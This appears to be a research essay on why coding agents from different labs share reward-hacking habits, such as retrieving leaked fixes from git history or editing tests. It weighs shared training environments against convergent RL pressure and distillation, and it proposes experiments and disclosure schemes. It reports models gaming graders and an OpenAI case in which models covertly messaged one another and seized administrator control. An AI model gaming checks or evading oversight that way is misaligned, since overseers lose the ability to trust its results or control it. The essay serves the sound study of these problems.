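Public knowledge explains how a model knows where to look for the fix, but not why it looks instead of working on the bug. Training could still be the cause even if the model explicitly reasons its way to looking. If a model reasoned during RL that benchmarks tend to leave the fix where it can be found, and then found it, RL would have reinforced that reasoning along with the commands.

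Some of the recorded searches may have been ordinary engineering. *FrogNano* (2026), a report on training a small coding agent, gives rules for distinguishing these from attempts to find the answer. The most reliable rule is to check the date of the commit that the model retrieved. If the commit is older than the task's starting point, the model was reading the project's history, as programmers do to find out how a bug was introduced. A search for the task's own issue number may be an attempt to find the hidden test, but the test isn't in the repository yet, so *FrogNano* treats the search only as a sign of intent.

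Gui allows for some of this by not counting `git log --all` or code that a model remembers from training. But the tiers rank searches by how far they go beyond an engineer's normal reach, which is a poor guide to intent. The lowest tier includes trying to download the fixed file, which has an obvious purpose, while the highest includes listing the system's header files, which a C programmer might do on any working day. For two entries behind the table, one for DeepSeek's model and one for GLM-5.3, Gui recorded only the listing of installed source trees, libraries or headers. Removing these entries would barely change the overall results. The read-only setting may also have encouraged searching, because a model that can't run its own fix has more reason to look for a reference copy.

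A model's searches for leaked answers could come from distillation as well as from leaky training. *SWE-Master* (2026) describes a model that was fine-tuned on other models' trajectories and then trained with RL. The harness blocked attempts to fetch the fix with Git and returned a warning. When the researchers lifted the block for a test on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, they identified 51 attempts at Git hacking after fine-tuning and 28 after RL. The model could not have benefited from such a search in either stage. It may have inherited the habit from its teachers, whose blocked attempts could have remained in the training examples, or from the Qwen model it was built on. The drop after RL also suggests that RL without a leak can weaken the habit, though it didn't remove it.

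Opus 4.8 retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful attempts on SWE-Bench Pro when Jain left the answers accessible. This complicates Gui's view that the model's clean record is a sign that Anthropic has fixed the reward hacking people reported in earlier Claude models. Jain ran the model at maximum effort, but effort alone probably doesn't explain the contrast with its clean record. Even at its lowest effort setting, Opus 4.8 lost 5 points on SWE-bench Multilingual when Jain closed the leaks.

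Opus 4.8 looks up answers in other settings but did not in Gui's tests. The read-only mode, the prompts or the lack of promising clues might explain the difference, but nobody has tested which. Finding no searches in one set-up is therefore weak evidence that a model's training was clean.

### Some leaky environment, or the same one?

The evidence bears on two easily confused claims: that a model learned to search for answers in some leaky environment, and that models from different labs learned to do so in the same environment.

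Suppose a model with leaky training would search on 60% of sealed tasks, and a model with clean training on 20%. If a model searches on one such task, the odds that it had leaky training triple. If models from two labs both search, the labs might have bought the same leaky environment, or each might have forgotten to remove later commits from its own. Each model would search on 60% of sealed tasks in either case, so the searches don't change the odds between these two explanations.

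The numbers are invented, and the true ratio could be much closer to one if reasoning alone often leads models to search. But the difference between the claims doesn't depend on these numbers. Searches for absent answers moderately support the view that many models were exposed to leaks in training, or learned from models that were, but they don't show that the labs shared anything.

The similar commands Gui lists are little evidence that the models trained in a shared environment. Models that trained in the same environment might copy its peculiarities, but Git has only a few ways to list commits that no branch leads to, and its public documentation describes them. Habits also vary between models from the same developer, so a loose resemblance between developers is weak evidence of a common source. MiniMax's two models searched on the same eight tasks in the table, but one read Git's raw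 storage on six of them and the other on one. Moonshot's Kimi K3 searched on three tasks and its Kimi K2.7 Code on none.

Gui's sample also leaves out some of the most relevant models. The harness relies on Anthropic's software kit, which OpenAI's GPT models don't support, and Gui excluded Qwen models because it was unclear which open versions matched those on Alibaba's cloud service. Ludwig and colleagues and the Qwen Team cover Qwen. METR observed OpenAI's o3, but that is an older model and the task was different. Jain ran newer models from both OpenAI and Anthropic on the same tasks, with the history removed and web access restricted, but published only their pass rates, not how often each model searched. So those results don't show whether the two companies' models search alike when there is nothing to find.

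## How to tell a shared source from convergent pressure

To tell whether two labs' models learned a reward-hacking habit from a shared source, researchers need observations that are likely if the source was shared and unlikely if similar pressures produced the habit separately. Searches for missing fixes can't show this. Biologists face the same problem when two species share a trait, as do editors comparing manuscripts and teachers comparing exam papers.

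### How the causes fit together

Training on text and other models' outputs before RL influences which exploits a model later tries. The RL environment determines which attempts earn a reward, and optimisation pressure makes those more frequent.

The causes also affect one another. Public GitHub projects supply both training text and training tasks. One lab's flawed environment can produce trajectories that another lab uses for fine-tuning, and descriptions of a well-known exploit end up in later models' training data. Labs that buy the most environments may also do the most RL. If those labs' models hacked more, the purchased environments and the extra training would explain it equally well.

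The test that researchers use to observe hacking can also make models look alike even when training did not. If a benchmark has only one loophole, every model that hacks it will exploit the same one. The way researchers run the benchmark can matter too. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that models tend to get right or wrong together. Within one model, such groups appeared when all the questions in one pass shared a random seed or the same worked examples in the prompt, but not when Ali drew each answer independently. Across 24 models, the largest pattern beyond overall skill was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on a single small Llama model. Researchers comparing exploit profiles should therefore vary the seeds and prompts, and check that the result holds when any one model is removed.

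### What each explanation predicts

| | Shared source | Convergent pressure | Inheritance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit profile | Close match, including oddities of the shared environment | Match on obvious exploits, but not on odd ones | Match with the teacher model or the text, including oddities |
| Timing | Hack appears after each lab starts using the environment | Hack appears once a lab does enough RL on weak graders and its model is skilled enough | Hack appears after the outputs or text become available, possibly before any RL |
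| Labs with no overlap | They lack the distinctive exploits | They hack in much the same ways | They lack the distinctive exploits unless they used the same outputs or text |
| After repair | New models trained on the repaired environment lose the exploit | New models find other weaknesses | The exploit persists until developers filter the data or stop rewarding it |

The profile row is the most useful for finished models, because outsiders can observe profiles without a lab's help. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had different profiles in ImpossibleBench, which is evidence against the simplest shared source. Matching profiles would have been harder to interpret, because Countdown-Code suggests that a student model can copy the form of its teacher's hack.

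Timing can rule out a source more easily than it can confirm one. A model can't have learned a hack from an environment that didn't exist until after the model was trained. But labs expanded their RL and their spending on environments over the same period that their models became more skilled, so a hack that spread during those years is consistent with shared environments, more RL, or more skilled models.

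Labs with no overlap would be the cleanest comparison, but they are hard to find. Two labs that have never bought from the same vendor may still use the same GitHub projects, the SWE-bench format and the same web text. A researcher can more realistically look for labs that do not share a particular environment.

The repair row applies only to models that train after the repair. A model that already has a habit of exploiting flaws may look for new ones, regardless of where the habit came from. Rogero describes an extreme case from 2026, in which OpenAI's models spent over two months exploiting an internal software-management system. They first used it to pass messages to one another and later gained administrator control. OpenAI revoked their access, patched the weaknesses and continued training. Within days the models found a new way to communicate through the same system. This shows that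 the habit persisted, but not how the models acquired it. To test the row's prediction, a lab would have to take a version of the model from before it trained on the flawed environment and train it on the repaired one.

### Why odd mistakes are better evidence

Scholars work out which manuscripts of an ancient text descend from which by looking at the errors they share. Correct readings are little help, since any faithful copy has them, and only some shared errors are useful. The University of Helsinki's reference entry *Error, indicative or significant* defines a significant error as one that several copyists could not easily make independently and that a later copyist could not easily correct. A companion entry, *Polygenesis*, covers cases where the same error arises separately, by chance or because the circumstances make it likely.

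Test-editing fails both conditions because almost any model with a failing test and write access could discover it, and a lab can remove it with a penalty. Repeatedly opening a file whose name only one vendor uses would be much better evidence of a shared source. A model is unlikely to produce that name independently, and a lab won't train the behavior away unless someone notices it.

The same reasoning can expose cheating in exams. In *Catching Cheating Students*, Levitt and Lin (2015) analysed a science course at an American university with 242 registered students. On a midterm where the professor suspected copying, the average pair of students shared 2.34 wrong answers, and pairs in adjacent seats shared about 1.1 more than other pairs. Adjacent pairs also shared about 1.2 more correct answers, but these matches added little to detection because good students agree on correct answers anyway.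 Among the 0.1% of pairs with the most unexpected matches on wrong answers, neighbours were about 62 times as common as chance would predict.

Friends who sit together may also study together, and could have learned the same mistakes. To check this, Levitt and Lin recorded the seats students chose before the final exam, then moved everyone to random seats. The pairs who had chosen to sit together no longer shared unusual numbers of wrong answers. Studying together would have affected their answers wherever they sat, so it can't explain the midterm results. Reseating the students kept them from copying each other but didn't change whether they had studied together. A good experiment on training environments also has to remove one possible cause of a shared mistake while leaving another in place.

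Biologists have worked out how much a shared trait is worth as evidence. Darwin thought that adaptive traits, such as the finlike limbs of whales and fish, were almost valueless for tracing ancestry, because swimming favours that shape in any animal. Sober and Steel (2015), in *Similarities as Evidence for Common Ancestry*, test this idea using the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. In one simple model, the ratio for common against separate ancestry is

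1 + ((1 − p)/p) × e^(−2rt),

where p is the probability that a species has the trait, r is the rate at which the trait changes, and t is the time since the two lines split. If the split is very recent, the ratio is close to 1/p. A trait with p = 0.5 then gives a ratio of about 2, and one with p = 0.01 gives about 100.

The exponential term shrinks as the lines diverge. If it has fallen to 0.1, the ratios are only 1.1 and 10.9. Models don't change according to this equation, but a habit that two labs' models picked up from a shared environment should similarly fade as the labs do more training afterward.

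Sober and Steel also show that Darwin's rule is too broad. Sharing a trait that selection favors is weaker evidence of common ancestry than sharing a neutral trait, and sharing a harmful trait is stronger evidence. A hack that earns reward is like an adaptive trait. Looking for a fix that doesn't exist, as the models in Gui's test did, wastes effort and is more like a harmful one, so an odd detail common to two models' searches would be especially strong evidence of a shared source. But selection can also preserve a trait by preventing change. The nearly universal genetic code is useful to every organism that has it, and it is still strong evidence of common ancestry. Similarly, a peculiar hack that later graders keep rewarding might survive long after two labs stopped using the environment where their models learned it.

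Similar behaviour in two labs' models can even be evidence against a shared source. For example, two labs might have used the same vendor, which penalises test-editing in all its environments. If both labs' models often edit tests, that suggests they trained somewhere else.

### How often unrelated models make the same mistake

All these methods require an estimate of how often a match would occur without copying, and for language models that rate is high. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared wrong answers in two large sets of benchmark results. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 42% of the time in one set and 60% in the other, about twice the baseline or more. Models agreed more often when they came from the same company, and also when they were more accurate. The best models from rival labs might therefore share some odd mistakes just because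 they are accurate.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when each model answers every question five times. It compares the result with a baseline that depends partly on how often the other models' wrong answers match on the same question. A question with one tempting wrong answer has a high baseline, so a match on it counts for less.

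Researchers could use the same method for exploits. Suppose, with invented figures, that two hacks by different labs' models use the same exploit 80% of the time on one task. If models A and B match on 80% of their hacks there, their match rate is typical. If they match 60% of the time on another task where the usual rate is 5%, the similarity would need explaining. The method could miss a source shared by every lab, however. If all the labs trained on the same flawed environment, all their models would match often, so the usual rate would be high and no pair would stand out.

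### Two matches with invented numbers

Suppose an investigator wants to know whether two labs' models learned to hack in the same vendor's environments. Both models edit tests. The investigator estimates a 0.9 probability of seeing this under a shared source and 0.8 under convergent pressure. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1.

The investigator then gives both models sealed tasks, and both look for a file whose name appears only in one vendor's environments. Even with a shared source, either model might have missed the file in training, so the investigator puts the probability of this result at 0.3. Under convergent pressure the investigator puts it at 0.003, which makes the result 100 times as likely under a shared source. All four probabilities are invented.

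| Observation in both models | Shared source | Convergent pressure | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a shared source, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They edit tests | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 22% |
| They look for one vendor's file name | 0.3 | 0.003 | 100 | 96% |

The last column starts from odds of 1 to 4 and multiplies them by the ratio. The observation that is *less* likely under a shared source is much better evidence for one, because convergent pressure hardly ever produces that observation. Even ten ordinary matches with a ratio of 1.125 each wouldn't make up the difference. They would multiply the odds by only about 3.2 if they were independent, and they may not be, because a model that edits tests is probably more likely to tamper with graders in other ways.

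The ratio of 100 compares only two explanations. A third is inheritance, where one lab fine-tuned its model on the other's trajectories. If inheritance would produce the shared file name with probability 0.1, the likelihood ratio of a shared source to inheritance is only 3. The file name would almost rule out coincidence, but the investigator would still need to know about the fine-tuning data to distinguish between the other two explanations.

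The calculation is also valid only if the investigator chose the file name before looking at the trajectories. Someone who instead checks 1,000 strange habits, each with a 0.003 chance of matching between the two models by coincidence, will find about three such matches on average. It is safer to find candidate habits in one set of trajectories and test them on another.

### Galton's problem

In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a study of marriage and descent in 350 societies and argued that they followed a general pattern of development. Francis Galton, a statistician, objected that societies may share a custom because they borrowed it or inherited it from a common ancestor. If so, the 350 societies aren't 350 independent pieces of evidence, a difficulty that became known as Galton's problem.

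Eight models that overwrite their tests may represent fewer than eight independent discoveries of the exploit, because several may have started from the same Qwen model or learned from the same teacher's outputs. A common correction divides the number of cases, n, by 1 + d(n − 1), where d measures how closely related the cases are, from 0 to 1. If d were 0.5, for example, the eight models would provide about as much evidence as 1.8 independent cases.

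This especially weakens arguments for convergent pressure, because they depend on labs having found the same exploit separately. It can also weaken the case for a shared vendor, if a third lab seems to confirm a match only because it distilled one of the first two labs' models. A cautious comparison would include one model per developer, only from developers that pretrained their own models, and would exclude models that share a known teacher. Outsiders can't be sure that the frontier labs' models don't share a teacher.

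### Training with and without the flaw

Experiments can avoid much of this guesswork. The simplest is to train one copy of a model with the suspect environment and another without it. But removing the environment also removes the practice it provides, so it is better to train both copies on the same tasks and repair the grader for only one. Both copies should have the same starting model, random seeds and amount of training.

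Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, ran an experiment of this kind on MBPP, a public set of short Python exercises. One arm based rewards on the original tests, about three per exercise, and the other on a separately generated set of about 105 per exercise. After fixing the main hypotheses and thresholds, Zhang trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 exercises for 400 steps, five times in each arm. Zhang then used the same design on small models from DeepSeek and Meta.

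Before training, Zhang audited the original tests by having the untrained model attempt each exercise 16 times. An exercise's leakiness was the share of passing attempts that were false passes, meaning that they failed the larger set of tests. During training, Zhang measured the share of false passes among the attempts that earned a reward. The two measures had a Spearman correlation of 0.80, where 1 means they ranked the exercises identically. Controlling for difficulty barely changed this, and the other two models had correlations of 0.81 and 0.70. On exercises the audit had flagged, 46% of the rewarded attempts were false passes, compared with 2% on the rest.

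Training did not make false passes more common. They were at their usual level from the first steps, and in most of the cases Zhang checked, the untrained models already produced the same characteristic wrong outputs. Doubling the training to 800 steps did not increase false passes in the DeepSeek and Meta models, although the test on Meta's model could have missed a moderate rise. Zhang concludes that the weak tests rewarded errors the models already made and did not teach them to exploit anything.

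This differs from Wu and Tang's experiment, in which test-overwriting became dominant. Their models could use one trick on every problem, whereas Zhang's models made different mistakes on different exercises. On the exercise with the most persistent false passes, the 55 programs Zhang confirmed as wrong were all different. In many groups of attempts, correct solutions also passed and earned the same reward, so GRPO did not favor the wrong ones.

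Zhang examined all 2,821 false passes from the Qwen runs and judged 48% to be wrong code. The others included correct programs that the larger set of tests had wrongly rejected. Using the weaker tests had little effect on general ability, with the two arms ending only 0.2 percentage points apart on other exercises.

The experiment shows that an audit that takes little effort can predict where a flawed grader will give false rewards. It doesn't show whether labs' models hack rewards in similar ways because they share environments, since all three models used the same exercises and none tampered with a grader. But two labs could each run the audit on an environment they had both bought. If their models earned false passes on different tasks, the environment would be a less likely source of any exploit the models shared.

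### When both causes are necessary

A fuller design crosses the environment with the training method. Researchers start with four copies of a model. Two train by RL, one in flawed environments and one in repaired versions. The other two never receive a reward, and learn from human-written solutions to the same tasks, again with flawed or repaired files around them. All four then attempt the same exploitable test tasks. Suppose they hack at these invented rates:

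| | Repaired environments | Flawed environments |
|---|---|---|
| Without RL | 1% | 2% |
| With RL | 5% | 40% |

The flaw raises hacking by 1 point without RL and by 35 points with RL. The difference, (40 − 5) − (2 − 1) = 34 points, is the interaction, the part of the effect that appears only when both causes are present.

The rise in hacking from 1% to 40% can't be divided uniquely between the environment flaw and RL, because 34 of the 39 points appear only when both are present. Counting the flaw first attributes 1 point to it and 38 to RL, while counting RL first attributes 4 to RL and 35 to the flaw, and the results support both splits equally. Averaging the two orders would give 18 points to the flaw and 21 to RL, but that is only a convention. The table does show the effect of a repair. Fixing the environments would cut hacking from 40% to 5%, and removing RL would cut it to 2%.

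A flawed environment does little harm unless training rewards the exploit, and training can reward an exploit only if the environment has a flaw. This can make it hard to tell a shared source from convergent pressure. The two explanations disagree about whether the flaws at different labs had a common origin, and showing that flaws and training both matter doesn't test that.

To distinguish a shared source from convergent pressure, two teams with no contact could each build coding environments from the same brief. Researchers would then train models from unrelated families, some in the same team's environments and others in different teams' environments. Suppose the models' exploit profiles overlap by 70% when they share a team's environments and by 55% when they don't. In this hypothetical case, most of the overlap would occur even with separately built environments, and sharing would add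 15 percentage points. Experiments on convergent pressure have not yet included this comparison.

### Planting a marker

A vendor could plant a harmless exploit rather than wait to find a peculiar one. In a few tasks, the grader might add a tiny bonus if the model names a temporary file `heron.tmp`. Each other buyer's copy would reward a different name, such as `walnut.tmp`. Later, an evaluator would give many labs' models ordinary coding tasks and count how often each name appears.

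If each lab's copy of an environment contains a different word, a model that favours its own lab's word probably learned it from the environment. If a model from a lab that never bought the environment favours one of these words, it probably learned the word from the outputs of the lab whose copy contained it. If models from several labs each favour their own lab's word but all rewrite tests in the same way, the words would show that each copy affected its lab's model separately, though the copies could still have the same flaw in their tests.

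The word must be rare enough that other models won't use it by chance, but common enough to appear during RL. *Behavioral Canaries* (2026), which plants markers to check whether RL fine-tuning used private documents, describes this trade-off. A single unusual symbol is so unlikely to appear in the model's early attempts that GRPO has almost no chance to reward it. The paper solves this by forcefully telling the model to use the marker. It also advises against any overlap between the marker and its trigger text, because the model might copy the text. Even after a rare marker appears, it can take a long time to spread, as Prime Intellect's secret words showed.

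A marker word would work only for future environments, and the labs would have to agree to it, since an undisclosed bonus amounts to tampering with a customer's model. The word would also have to stay secret until the tests were over, because models could learn it from the web once it appeared there.

Another approach, which needs no marker, is to analyse a model's internal layers. *LaRA* (2026) uses this to try to determine whether the model's RL training included a given problem, and tests the method on three open models whose developers published their training data. Outsiders could in principle use such a method to look for tasks that two open-weight models were both trained on. For closed models, the labs would have to run it themselves. Even a reliable result would show only that a model had trained on a task, not that it had learned to hack it.

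### Starting from older models

Wu and Tang chose older models because a model that has already been through RL may bring exploits into an experiment. But older models may still represent cheating in a general way. To check, Wu and Tang gave their models pairs of sentences about everyday life that differed in whether someone took an illegitimate shortcut. They called the average difference in the models' internal activity a "shortcut direction". This direction was almost the same before and after RL, whether or not the training environment allowed hacking, but activity along it rose as hacking became more common. RL apparently increased the models' use of a representation they already had. This doesn't show that the models would have hacked before RL, since a model can represent shortcuts without taking them.

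A stricter experiment would pretrain a small model on text with accounts of test-tampering removed, then use RL in environments with exploitable tests. If the model still learned to tamper, neither earlier RL nor written accounts would be necessary for the behavior. But small models may fail to find difficult exploits, as EleutherAI's did, so a negative result would be weak evidence about frontier training.

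### How OpenAI traced a verbal habit

A lab can investigate its own models far more directly than an outsider can. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) explains why its models began mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 and kept rising in later models.

In usage records, ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of those mentioning goblins. OpenAI then compared outputs from RL training that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because it tended to score the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked.

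The reward applied only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, but the words also became more common without that prompt, by nearly the same proportion. Supervised fine-tuning reuses outputs from earlier models, and OpenAI thinks this helped spread the words. Many examples in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data contained them. The company retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered the data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it used the words even more than GPT-5.4 did.

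This is the closest published case of a developer tracing an arbitrary habit in a finished model back to a particular reward. The habit was easier to trace because it was odd, as the manuscript scholars would expect. If models had become friendlier instead, dozens of rewards might have been responsible. The case also combines two explanations, since a flawed reward started the habit and model outputs apparently carried it forward.

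The tracing rests on correlations, as OpenAI doesn't report retraining a model without the Nerdy reward to see whether the goblins disappeared. The case also concerns a single company and a figure of speech, so it can't show where coding exploits came from. But the same steps would work for coding exploits. A lab could pick one, compare trajectories with and without it on the same tasks, and list the environments whose graders scored the trajectories with it higher. If two labs did this for the same exploit, they could compare their lists.

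### What labs and vendors would need to disclose

A common supplier would only partly explain why models from different labs share an exploit. Each step between the sale of an environment and an exploit in the finished model requires different records as evidence.

| Record | Held by | What it could establish |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers of each environment, with versions and delivery dates | Vendors | Whether both labs had the same package before the exploit appeared |
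| Environments in each training stage, with the number of attempts | Labs | Whether the labs used what they bought, and for RL or fine-tuning |
| Grader code, known flaws and dates of repairs | Vendors and labs | Whether the flaw was still open during training |
| Reward scores and hack counts, with the earliest trajectories containing each exploit | Labs | Whether the model discovered the exploit there or arrived with it |
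| Sources and filters for fine-tuning data | Labs | Whether another model could have passed on the exploit |
| Penalties for hacking | Labs | Whether later training changed the exploit profile |

Trajectories are especially important because a flaw may be hard to see in the code and would not appear in a list of purchases. *Avalon-M1* lists environment faults by type in a table, with the number of environments repaired for each. Code review had missed many of these types, which were first found when the model attempted the tasks. Answers had leaked through error messages, feedback, mounted files and version history. The audit also found agents probing the platform in 25 environments.

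Labs are unlikely to publish all these records because rivals would see what they train on, and vendors have customers to protect. Both could instead share the records in confidence with a government body that already tests models, such as CAISI in the United States or AISI in Britain, or with an independent evaluator such as METR. The recipient could publish only its findings, for example that two unnamed labs had trained on the same 400 flawed tasks before their models showed the same exploit.

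The labs could check for overlap without handing over the environments. Each lab would compute a fingerprint of every task file, a short code that changes if the file does, and send the fingerprints to a recipient that looks for matches. A small edit would hide a match, so the labs should fingerprint individual files as well as whole packages. The recipient could identify public files by computing their fingerprints itself. To prevent that, the labs could mix a shared secret key into the calculation and not give it to the recipient.

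If two labs filed complete records and had no environments in common, investigators could rule out a shared package of environments for those models and look instead at common recipes, teacher models and convergent pressure. Voluntary disclosures can't support that conclusion, because a company may be more willing to write about a harmless quirk than about a faulty coding environment it paid for.
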